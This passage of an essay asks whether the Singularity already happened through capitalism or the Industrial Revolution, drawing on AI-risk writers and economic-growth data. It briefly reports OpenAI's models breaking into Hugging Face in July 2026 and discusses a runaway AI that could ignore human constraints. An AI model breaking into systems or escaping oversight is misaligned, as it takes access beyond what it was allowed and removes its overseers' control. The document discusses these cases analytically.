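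Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross's talk made the same case as *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay that another science fiction writer had published that month (Chiang, 2017). But Stross wants to learn from companies how AI will behave, while Chiang wants to explain why technology executives fear it. Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking machine that covers the Earth in strawberry fields. He found it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could, yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that companies already behave this way. They lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition. He concludes that executives have imagined a superintelligence that resembles their own firms, and that their fears do not reflect a real threat.

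Chiang concedes that corporations do not act autonomously and that the people in charge of them are presumably capable of insight. He thinks capitalism erodes this capacity by leading people to accept the market's judgement of what is good. Still, his essay ends by asking companies to behave better, which assumes that someone inside them can be persuaded.

The British philosopher Nick Land went much further, and earlier. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), published the same year as Vinge's essay, he wrote that what looks to us like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The underlying idea is a loop in which capital pays for machines, machines raise profits, and profits pay for better machines. Land thinks this process uses people to assemble an intelligence that will not need them, even though they believe they are using the process for their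 own ends. He welcomes this outcome. In *Meltdown* (1994) he called the process a "technocapital singularity" and traced its beginnings to the Renaissance.

Taken literally, an invasion from the future would put the effect before its cause. A more charitable reading is that capitalism is to artificial superintelligence as an acorn is to an oak, so we cannot understand its early stages without knowing what they lead to. But we know what acorns become because we have seen oaks, and nobody has seen the intelligence Land describes. A self-reinforcing process is not evidence of one, since fires and epidemics are self-reinforcing too. Land's theory also supports a past Singularity less than it seems to, because if capitalism is an intelligence still assembling itself, the superhuman mind that Vinge's definition requires is still in the future, as it was for Vinge.

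### More people, but not a deeper mind

Yudkowsky replies most fully to these arguments in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site he helped set up. He distinguishes mental work that people can divide among themselves from work that they can't. Designing an airliner involves thousands of separate parts, and Boeing can design a far better one than its best engineer could alone. Choosing a move in the board game Go can't be divided this way. In 2010, before computers had mastered the game, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its strongest player, but he would have played little better with all his colleagues' help, and the world champion would have beaten them.

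AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* makes a similar point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, in which a system thinks faster than a human mind, combines many minds, or thinks better than a human mind. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.

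A chess game in 1999 tested whether a crowd could outplay the best human. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the Internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move and had a day to think about it. Strong young players advised them, and many voters consulted computers. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Organisation had let the crowd play far better than its average member could, but not better than the best human.

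In a 2005 chess tournament, by contrast, a well-organised group did outplay the best individuals. The tournament allowed any combination of people and machines, as Vinge had recommended in 1993, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. But the computers supplied the depth of calculation, and chess programs have since become so strong that human partners add little. The result favours Vinge's idea of combining people and machines, but it isn't evidence of a superhuman intelligence in the nineteenth century, when people had no such machines.

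Science is a harder case for Yudkowsky. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 using a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854, which Einstein learned about from his friend Marcel Grossmann. No one person would have developed the theory from scratch. A scientific community can work on a problem for longer than a lifetime and keep what its members discover, so it reaches deeper ideas than any member could have reached alone. A reader commenting on the AISafety.info article suggested that sufficiently clever organisation might give a group depth and even speed. The history of science partly supports the claim about depth.

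Yet someone had to be able to understand each step. Riemann understood his geometry and Einstein his theory, and thousands of students now learn both. This matters for Vinge's second condition, the failure of understanding. Arbital argues that a company is not usually unpredictable in Vinge's sense, because its ideas come from people and other people can follow them. The exception is a firm whose researchers know something that nobody else does, though outsiders can still learn the secret.

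Firms also think at human speed. Dividing the work can finish a project sooner, but only up to a point. Fred Brooks, who managed a huge operating system project at IBM in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The newcomers need training, and everyone has more people to talk to. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible conversations and a hundred have 4,950. By this measure, a company lacks even Vinge's weak superhumanity, which comes from speed alone.

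In parts of the market, computers now trade faster than people can. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour, with computers doing much of the trading. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. But computers were few and weak before the 1970s, and tin traders in Hayek's day had to read telegrams themselves before they could act on the news.

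Yudkowsky's remaining argument about intelligence concerns Good's loop. A firm is made up almost entirely of people, whose brains it cannot redesign. It can reorganise its staff, but he thinks this more often produces bureaucracy than better thinking. Few firms try even the easy improvements. Hardly any, for example, let their staff bet on whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the odds would embarrass the managers. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking might gain much more from each improvement.

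Chip design is the obvious counterexample, and Sullivan raised it in a second message to Finney and colleagues. Engineers use today's chips to lay out and simulate tomorrow's, so a chip company improves part of what it thinks with in every generation. He doubted that people could design current chips without the previous ones. This feedback loop has run for half a century without causing runaway growth. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The tools kept getting better, but the problems got harder and the engineers had the same brains. Sullivan had written that he could see why such a process would be exponential, but not why it would be explosive.

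### Do firms have goals, and can anyone stop them?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within a month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), which accepts half of Chiang's comparison. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for votes, so Alexander thinks it makes sense to group them with future superintelligences as non-human optimisers. All of them will disregard things that people care about. The people at Facebook know that its users value offline friendships, for example, but the company isn't rewarded for acting on that knowledge.

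Alexander denies that this makes the fear of AI groundless. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he writes, but nobody concludes that fusion power will never exist. He also rejects Chiang's psychological explanation of the fear, because a critic can explain away any worry by finding a resemblance between it and the person who holds it. It would be absurd, for example, to dismiss global warming because Hollywood celebrities talk about it and Hollywood has its own scandals. The theory also did not start in Silicon Valley. Alexander credits it to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago.

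This argument is logically hard to fault, though several of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and was using AI only to introduce the subject. By the same logic, if the likeness between companies and superintelligences can't show that AI is harmless, it can't show that companies are superintelligent. Evolution produced the eye without any intelligence, so a system can optimise very powerfully without being a mind.

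Arbital questions whether companies even have coherent goals, since a company has no single will. Its executives want to stay out of prison and get home for dinner, and they will give up profit to do so. Tobacco companies behaved appallingly for decades, but the people in them would have refused to turn themselves into paperclips. Even the largest company also faces rivals, governments and customers who are as clever as its own people and think as fast. An AI far ahead of everyone else could ignore such constraints.

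Knowledge gets lost inside organisations as well. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post about unfriendly AI (UFAI), says that people are probably already components of one, since they work for corporations. It adds that corporations make poor AIs because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, the senior officials who approved the launch never heard of the warning, and seven astronauts died.

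The strongest historical case for a company that escaped control is the East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade in spices. By 1765 it was collecting the taxes of Bengal, and it kept collecting them through a famine a few years later that killed millions. Its army came to rival Britain's in size. But the company was hardly a single agent pursuing a goal. The directors in London often opposed the expensive wars of conquest, but a letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, and the company's men in India were making their own fortunes. The company also didn't escape control permanently. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, took away its trading privileges in stages, and ended its rule in 1858. For Indians, who had no say in any of this, the company was as uncontrollable as anything Vinge imagined. Another human organisation, the British state, finally removed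 it and then ruled in its place.

An economy would resemble a runaway AI more closely if it ran without people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander discussed proposals to automate companies as well as their workers, and imagined an economy like a strategy game, in which players mine resources to conquer territory where they can mine more resources. Most of Yudkowsky's objections would not apply to such an economy, because its components could run faster than people, would have no private lives, and could be redesigned. The objections do apply fully to every company before the computer, because those companies depended on people to think.

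### Social technologies

Even if markets and corporations are not minds, they can do much that no mind can. Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans treat them as social technologies, along with bureaucracies and democracies. Each works by discarding information. A price, an election result and a figure for national income all reduce millions of choices and circumstances to something a person can act on, and nobody can recover the details from the summary. Without such summaries, people could not coordinate on a large scale.

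The losses can be serious. Central bankers who watched a few key variables, such as inflation, thought the economy was stable while trouble built up in the housing market, and the crisis of 2008 followed. The price of coal leaves out the harm done by carbon dioxide unless a government taxes emissions. Alexander's complaint about Facebook can also be explained this way, without an optimiser that has a will of its own, because the people who run a system have little reason to attend to things nobody measures.

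Farrell and Shalizi developed the idea in their 2026 paper, using the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago as one example. Merchants there sorted wheat into a few grades, so that a buyer in New York could order a thousand bushels without looking at them. Hayek's price system depends on conventions like this, because "the price of wheat" means nothing until somebody has decided which wheat counts as the same. The owners of the grain elevators, the great warehouses beside the railways, profited from the grades by buying good and poor wheat and mixing them until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how. They were fighting identifiable people who profited from a crude summary, and they partly won. Illinois put the elevators under state regulation in 1871, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so six years later.

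On this view, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, belong to the same family. They summarise an enormous body of human writing and let people rearrange it, as a market lets people rearrange resources. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues think that people mistake such systems for agents because stories about characters are easier to follow than statistics, and they see the chatbot as a successor to characters like Peter Rabbit. People have long talked about markets and states as agents too. On this account, people and other animals can notice that the world has changed, revise their picture of it and choose new goals, but markets, states and language models cannot. These technologies depend on people's ideas, which they organise and pass on.

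Hayek's example of the tin market supports this. People thought of every useful response, from the thinner coating to the reopened mine, and they learned from the price only that such ideas had become worth having.

This view supports the historical parallel that Shalizi drew in 2010. On this view, the nineteenth century brought vast systems that process information and disrupt lives, and AI may be another, but none of them has a mind or intentions. The claim about the past is more secure than the claim about AI. Farrell and his co-authors grant that engineers might one day build artificial agents, but insist that language models are not agents and that making them larger will not change this. That position was easier to maintain in early 2025 than after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were doing more than summarising, whether or not they intended anything.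 If they or their successors turn out to be agents, AI will differ from the markets and bureaucracies of the Industrial Revolution in the respect that mattered most to Vinge.

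## How sudden was the rise in economic growth?

Vinge expected the Singularity to be fast and enormous, and a transition can be both without being caused by a superhuman mind. Economic historians can test the speed of the Industrial Revolution, and part of its scale, by estimating how much people produced, when output began to grow and how quickly it grew. Since the 1980s, most revisions to these estimates have made the Industrial Revolution look more gradual.

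The usual measure is income per head, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. Growth rates are easy to compare by doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage. Income that grows by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and income that grows by 2% doubles in about 35.

### Output before there were statistics

Governments began to publish full national accounts only in the 1930s and 1940s. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* says that no official statistics cover the whole of any economy before 1900, so historians work from records that people kept for other reasons.

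The most ambitious reconstruction for Britain is by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*. To estimate a medieval wheat harvest, they start with the area of arable land, subtract the third to a half that farmers left fallow, and work out how much of the rest grew wheat. They multiply that by the yield per acre, subtract the grain that farmers kept for seed, and value what remains at the prices of 1700. For oats, they also subtract what the farm horses ate. The medieval yields come from accounts that officials kept for the lords of manors. For the early modern period, the team infers yields from probate inventories, which list and value a dead person's possessions, including a farmer's crops. From the early eighteenth century, they use farmers' account books.

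The estimates involve guesses at every step. The manorial accounts mostly cover the lord's own land, and historians disagree about whether peasants got better or worse yields on theirs. The accounts stop in 1492 and the inventories start in 1553, leaving a sixty-year gap. Livestock output is even harder to estimate, because historians have paid less attention to milk yields and slaughter rates than to crops. Broadberry and colleagues call their livestock figures provisional.

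Historians can also estimate the size of the economy by adding up incomes, because whatever people pay for a product ends up as somebody's wages, rent or profit. Wages are especially useful because many employers recorded what they paid their builders. Daily wages, adjusted for prices, show large swings but no lasting improvement in England from the late thirteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, whereas the output figures show slow growth. A later version of the paper, also called *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, suggests that people may have worked more days in the year. A labourer who goes from 200 days to 300 at the same daily wage earns 50% more, but daily wages don't show the increase.

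For many countries, historians can only infer income from wages and the share of people living in towns. The Maddison Project, which collects such work from around the world, now has close to 2,800 estimates for the years before 1820, up from 158 in Angus Maddison's original dataset. Having more estimates doesn't always make them more reliable. Maddison thought that American incomes had overtaken British ones in the early twentieth century, but a newer comparison of prices puts the two level in 1880, a shift of about twenty years, even though these are two of the best-documented economies in the world. The problem is greater for China. Working backwards with the official Chinese growth rates and 2011 prices gives incomes before the 1950s that are too low to survive on. The project avoids this by using slower growth rates, and Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the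 evolution of the world economy*, still base most of their historical comparisons on 1990 prices.

### Britain's slow start

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by about 0.5% a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 1.6% a year over the next three decades, which looked like a take-off. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut these estimates to less than 0.2% and about 0.5%.

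Much of the difference comes from the weight given to cotton. Cotton mills grew very fast and left good statistics, so they dominated the older indexes of industrial output. Suppose cotton grows by 8% a year and the rest of industry by 1%. Industry as a whole then grows by 3.3% if cotton makes up a third of it, but by only 1.7% if cotton makes up a tenth. Crafts and Harley gave more weight to trades like building and leather-working, which employed far more people and had changed much less.

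Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the low figures miss much of what was new, such as better products and the work of women and children in trades that left few records. They also pointed out that a national average can hide a revolution in one region, and Lancashire certainly had one. But the new figures have held up fairly well, and they indicate that most of Britain changed slowly until about 1830.

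If Britain grew more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than people had thought, it must have been richer at the start, so some growth must have come earlier. Broadberry and colleagues found that English income per head did grow earlier, by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700. British income per head then grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, close to what Crafts and Harley had estimated. The doubling time fell from about 350 years to about 145. Growth came in bursts, during the Black Death, in the later seventeenth century, from 1780 to 1801, and after 1830.

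The Black Death belongs on that list because it left the survivors with more land each, so they grew richer without learning to produce anything more efficiently. To separate gains like these from gains in efficiency, *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity, which is how much people can produce from a given amount of land, labour and equipment.

Their method starts from the fixed supply of land that had worried Ricardo. Wages fell as the population grew, and rose when plague killed people. The simplest version of their model is

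w = φ − αl + a

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l the logarithm of the number of workers, a the logarithm of productivity, and φ a constant. The number α measures how strongly population pushes wages down. Comparing wages and population just before and after the Black Death gives an α of 0.7, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 60% with no change in productivity. If wages move by more or less than the change in population can explain, productivity must have changed.

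England had almost the same population and wages in the 1630s as around 1300, which suggests that three centuries had brought no lasting gain in productivity. Then population and wages began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Even at 5% a decade, productivity takes about 140 years to double.

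The numbers are uncertain. The statistical range for the last period runs from 3% to 8% a decade. According to Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), the first draft by Bouscasse and colleagues put growth between 1600 and 1810 at 4% a decade, twice the final figure. Their March 2023 draft put it at 3%. All of these versions date the start of growth to 1600, but that is only the most likely date. Their simplest model gives a 60% chance that growth began before 1640.

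The 5% also depends on what counts as productivity. Coal made industry less dependent on the land, as Wrigley stressed, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the importance of land in production fell by about half between 1760 and 1860. They count this as a change in the structure of the economy, not as productivity growth. When they hold the importance of land constant, productivity grows by 16% a decade after 1800, fast enough to double in little more than forty years. The larger number is probably the better measure of how sudden the Industrial Revolution was, since escaping the limits of land is a large part of what made it revolutionary. Energy consumption in England and Wales also accelerated. It rose by about a third between 1700 and 1750, and by a factor of three and a half between 1800 and 1850, according to figures they take from Wrigley.

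### The world speeds up later

The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that average world income per head rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, a nearly fourteenfold increase that averaged 1.3% a year. The centre says there were earlier pockets of growth, but the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. That date partly reflects the data, because the project's regional estimates start in that year.

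An average over two centuries does not show when growth was fastest. Maddison's own estimates, from *The World Economy* (2001), divide those centuries into shorter periods. They are older than the project's latest figures, but later revisions have not changed the general pattern.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English income per head (Broadberry and colleagues) | 1270–1700 | 0.20% | 350 years |
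| English productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 1600–1800 | 0.2% | 350 years |
| British income per head (Broadberry and colleagues) | 1700–1870 | 0.48% | 145 years |
| British income per head (Deane and Cole) | 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 44 years |
| British income per head (Crafts and Harley) | 1800–1830 | 0.5% | 140 years |
| English productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 1810–1860 | 0.5% | 140 years |
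| World income per head (Maddison) | 1820–1870 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| World income per head (Maddison) | 1870–1913 | 1.3% | 54 years |
| World income per head (Maddison) | 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 76 years |
| World income per head (Maddison) | 1950–1973 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| World income per head (Maddison) | 1973–1998 | 1.3% | 52 years |

Growth was fastest between 1950 and 1973, when western Europe and Japan rebuilt after the war and caught up with American methods. Population was also growing fast, so gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, grew by nearly 5% a year and doubled in about fifteen years. If the Singularity is the time when technology develops fastest, as the old Extropian FAQ said, then growth figures suggest it came in this period, nearly two centuries after the steam engine.

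### DeLong's two stages

Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, is Shalizi's best-known supporter in the field. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) adopts the phrase and gives economic reasons for it. Before 1800, he writes, the economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. Historians needed a span of perhaps 500 years to see any change, so they could treat the economy as the background to what kings and priests did. Since about 1750 it has changed so fast that it drives events. In the richest countries, only a small and shrinking share of people still farm, weave or dig for a living, and most of them tend machines.

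He divides the transition into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that "opens up the possibilities" and one from 1870 to 2010 that "sets the patterns" for what comes after. In an introduction he added when he reposted the essay, he dates "the real singularity in human history" to 1776–1914, a period that ends partway through his second stage. He also calls the transformation incomplete in that introduction. In 2013 only about a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year.

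In a later book, *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), DeLong explains why 1870 matters so much. He estimates that the world's stock of useful knowledge grew by about 0.45% a year in the century before 1870 and by about 2.1% a year afterwards. Before 1870, population growth had offset most of the gains from invention. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that it was questionable whether all the machines yet made had lightened anybody's daily toil, and he kept the sentence in his 1871 edition. After 1870, industrial research laboratories made invention routine, large corporations put the results to use, and steamships and telegraphs spread them around the world.

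DeLong calculates his index of knowledge from income and population, so it isn't independent evidence for the growth figures. But Maddison's estimates also show world growth more than doubling after 1870. British income per head grew slightly more slowly in the decades after 1870 than in the half-century before, so the acceleration came from other countries, led by the United States and Germany.

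If DeLong is right about 1870, Shalizi's original end date of 1918 looks much too early. World income per head a little more than doubled between 1820 and 1913 and has risen roughly sixfold since.

### Beyond income

Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infected abscess that antibiotics might have cured, but they did not yet exist. Income figures account poorly for such goods because there is no 1836 price to compare with today's. In 1998, DeLong tried to allow for this with an adjustment that multiplies the growth since 1800 by about four. On his figures, world income per head rose from around $200 in 1800 to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. It therefore grew about 0.8% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1.6% in the second half and 2.3% in the twentieth century.

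Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* looks at measures other than income over the three thousand years up to 2000. Average life expectancy in the world probably stayed between about 25 and 30 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. Nearly everybody had lived in extreme poverty, but by 2000 most people did not. Energy use per person in the leading regions of East and West had risen slowly for millennia and then rose sharply shortly after 1800, as did the power of their armies. Less than 1% of people lived in a democracy in 1800, compared with more than half in 2000.

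Muehlhauser also looked for other events that had changed these trends and found none. He estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population, but it had no lasting effect on any of his measures. The fall of Rome isn't visible in them either. He concludes that no other transition in recorded history had a comparable effect, though the adoption of farming, which predates written records, may have.

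This is the best evidence that the Industrial Revolution was exceptional in scale, but it is weaker evidence that the change was sudden. On a chart covering three thousand years, a century is about 3% of the width, so a rise that took four generations looks almost vertical. Muehlhauser himself describes the curves as bending over the period from about 1800 to 1880. Some of the measures also have problems. The democracy scores begin in 1800, so he had to set every earlier year to zero, and the figures for energy and armies cover only the leading regions.

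The improvements didn't arrive together either. In 1841 life expectancy at birth was about 25 in Manchester, the most industrial city in the world, compared with an English average of around 40. Most of the gain in world life expectancy came after 1900, with clean water, vaccines and later antibiotics. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that industrialisation caused the other changes, but says this could well be wrong and is hard to prove. He also found no long-run measure of how happy people were or how well they got along.

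Even a doubling of life expectancy falls well short of Vinge's yardstick, the change from chimpanzee to human.

### When did capitalism begin?

The dates so far are for industrial growth. Anyone who thinks the Singularity was capitalism needs different dates, and historians have proposed a wide range.

Marx dated the capitalist era from the sixteenth century. He thought it began when English landlords drove peasants off the land and left them with nothing to sell but their labour. The historian Robert Brenner gave a more precise version in 1976. After the Black Death, English lords failed to force the peasants back into serfdom, but the peasants failed to win full ownership of their farms. Lords could therefore lease land to whichever tenant would pay most. Tenants who wanted to keep their farms had to produce more cheaply than their rivals, so they improved their methods and hired wage labourers.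 On Brenner's account, this competition was taking hold in the English countryside from the later fifteenth century, but not in France, where peasants had more secure rights to their land.

The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein argued in *The Modern World-System* (1974) that capitalism began across several countries in a "long sixteenth century", from about 1450 to 1640, when trade joined western Europe, the Baltic and the Americas in a single division of labour. Polish serfs who grew grain for Amsterdam and slaves who cut sugar cane in Brazil were part of it because they produced for a world market. Brenner replied in 1977 that Wallerstein had confused capitalism with trade, which is much older. If trade were enough to define capitalism, its origin could be dated back to the merchants of medieval Venice.

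Other definitions of capitalism give much later dates. Polanyi thought England had no real labour market until the new Poor Law of 1834. If capitalism requires that most people live by selling their labour, the world as a whole became capitalist only in this century, when wage and salary earners reached about half of all workers.

The early dates fit badly with a sudden transition. World growth began to pick up only in 1820, 370 years after 1450, and took 500 years to reach its fastest rate. That is slow even by the standard of Vinge's soft takeoff. The early dates also weaken the link between the transition and economic growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow in the first 150 years of Wallerstein's world-system, and that real wages fell heavily as the population recovered from the plague. For the world as a whole, Maddison estimates that income per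 head grew by about 0.05% a year between 1500 and 1820, a rate at which it would take some 1,400 years to double.

Brenner's account fits better, because growth in England began within a century or so of the change he describes. Bouscasse and colleagues note that it began before the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which supports the Marxist view that economic change came before political change. But they also list the Reformation, printing and overseas trade as possible causes, and the dates alone aren't enough to choose between these explanations. Growth was also very slow, at 2% a decade, so productivity would have risen by about an eighth in the lifetime of a farmer who reached sixty.

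Capitalism was plausibly one of several conditions for the rise in growth. Those who see it as the cause could cite Robert Allen, another economic historian, who argues that growth in the seventeenth century left England with high wages and a large coal industry, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour by burning coal. DeLong likewise lists "proto-capitalist institutions" alongside printing, science, cheap energy, export markets and political divisions that kept any one state from stifling them. If capitalism was in place for three centuries before growth took off, something else has to explain the timing. The Dutch had private firms, wage labour and a stock exchange in the seventeenth century, but their growth stalled. Soviet income per head roughly quadrupled between 1928 and 1970 with hardly any private firms.

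Crawford (2022) thinks the same is true of the Industrial Revolution. He complains that people focus too narrowly on steam and coal, when both were part of broader, longer trends. He may well be right about the causes, but the further back one traces a Singularity, the less it looks like a distinct event.

### Two lifetimes

Textbooks usually date the Industrial Revolution to 1760–1830. Deane and Cole estimate that average income in Britain roughly doubled over those years, while Crafts and Harley estimate that it rose by about 25%. It would have risen by 40% at the average rate that Broadberry and colleagues give for 1700–1870.

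If she was a labourer, she probably gained less. The real wages of unskilled builders fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, and by some estimates they hardly rose for a few decades after that. Engels thought that employers had taken the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the weak wage growth mainly to rapid population growth, which held wages back. Whatever the cause, she would have had trouble noticing the trend. The price of wheat more than doubled between 1798 and 1801 after bad harvests, and this affected her standard of living more than seventy years of the Industrial Revolution did.

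South Korea between 1960 and 2000 came much closer to meeting Vinge's condition of speed than Britain ever did. By Maddison's estimates, Korean income per head rose from about $1,200 to about $14,000 in 1990 dollars, doubling about every eleven years. Life expectancy rose from about 55 to 76. The share of workers in farming fell from around two-thirds in the early 1960s to about a tenth in 2000, a change that took England more than three centuries.

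But Korea could move so fast because other countries had gone first. The Pohang steelworks, which opened in 1973, used Japanese technology, and Japanese engineers helped build it. Planners in Seoul, like Japan's a century earlier, had models to study and knew which industries they would need. Britain had no model to follow and took several generations to industrialise. The countries that changed fastest were the ones that could best foresee what was coming, whereas Vinge expected rapid change to come as a surprise.

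## Was world growth ever heading for a mathematical singularity?

At the pace of the three centuries before 1820, the world economy would have taken more than two hundred years to double. In the 1950s and 1960s, it took about fifteen. If doubling times keep shrinking, they can reach zero on a definite date. Several researchers fitted curves to centuries or millennia of population or output and found that the curves became infinite early in the twenty-first century. This is a mathematical singularity, and it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. If world history followed such a curve, the Industrial Revolution may have been only a period of rapid growth within an acceleration that began thousands of years earlier.

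### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy that grows by a constant percentage obeys the equation

dY/dt = gY

Here Y is the size of the economy, dY/dt is the amount it adds per year, and g is the growth rate. The solution is Y = Y₀e^(gt), where Y₀ is the size at the start, t is the number of years since then, and e is about 2.718. At a given growth rate, small and large economies take the same time to double. Y eventually exceeds any given size, but it is finite on every date.

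Hyperbolic growth follows a slightly different equation:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the percentage growth rate is now aY^b, where a and b are constants. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the rate rises as the economy grows. If b is 1, for example, the growth rate doubles when the economy doubles in size.

To solve the equation, put everything that involves Y on one side and integrate from the starting date:

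Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The left side is 1 divided by Y^b, so it shrinks as the economy grows. The right side falls by the same amount, ab, every year. A positive number that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and 1/Y^b can reach zero only if Y becomes infinite. Counted in years from the start, that date is

T = 1/(abY₀^b)

Because aY₀^b is the initial growth rate, T is easy to calculate. With b equal to 1 and initial growth of 1% a year, Y reaches infinity after 100 years. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. Yudkowsky's sketch of computers that design faster computers works the same way. With b equal to 0.5, Y reaches infinity after 200 years, so a smaller positive b only postpones the infinity.

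### Why more people might mean faster growth

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives an economic reason for growth to behave like this. In Kremer's model, anyone can use an idea without using it up. If one farmer works out a better crop rotation, every other farmer can copy it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everybody benefits from what they invent. The model also adopts Malthus's assumption that people turn any income above subsistence into more children, which keeps the population at whatever size current technology can feed. A larger population therefore produces more ideas, which allow the population to grow further.

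The simplest version takes a few lines. Suppose that output is Ap^α, where p is the number of people, A is the level of technology, and α is less than 1 because the land is fixed. Income per head is then Ap^(α−1), and Malthus's assumption holds it at subsistence. If technology improves by 1%, population has to rise by 1/(1 − α) per cent to bring income back down. If each person has new ideas at the same average rate c, technology grows at the rate cp. Population therefore grows at the rate

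cp/(1 − α)

which is proportional to population itself. That is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1.

Kremer also tested his model in a way that did not depend on the world total. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. His model predicts that the regions with the most people would advance fastest. By 1500 the Old World led, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, as predicted, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The result is striking but rests on five cases, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate.

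The model explains why growth might accelerate in the world as a whole, but not why Britain, which had about 1% of the world's people in 1800, industrialised first.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois's department of electrical engineering, had published almost the same equation in 1960, in a *Science* paper called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills, but people can talk to one another and form coalitions. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a species with good enough communications would act like a single player in a game against nature, and that its growth rate would therefore rise with its numbers.

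They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted their equation to them. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that whenever the time left halves, the population roughly doubles. The average error was about 7%, which is remarkably small for a formula with three adjustable numbers that covers nearly two thousand years. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, give or take five and a half years. Napoleon, the paper added, could have worked out the date to within thirty years, and Charlemagne to within three hundred.

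The paper was at least half a joke. Its doomsday fell on von Foerster's birthday, 13 November, and he and his colleagues told readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". TIME nevertheless reported that he was predicting human extinction with "earnest and scholarly equations".

These are the formula's values for 1 January of each year, next to rounded figures based on United Nations estimates.

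| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

In early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. There are about 8.3 billion.

For a long time, though, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. The management scientist Stuart Umpleby pointed this out in *Science* in 1987, in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still slightly ahead around 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and doomsday. For more than thirty years, population totals alone gave no reason to reject the formula.

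Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to about 2.1% by 1980 and 3.7% by 2000. The actual rate was clearly below the formula's from the late 1970s, but the population was by then so far above the formula's prediction that the prediction took about another fifteen years to overtake it.

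### How the loop broke

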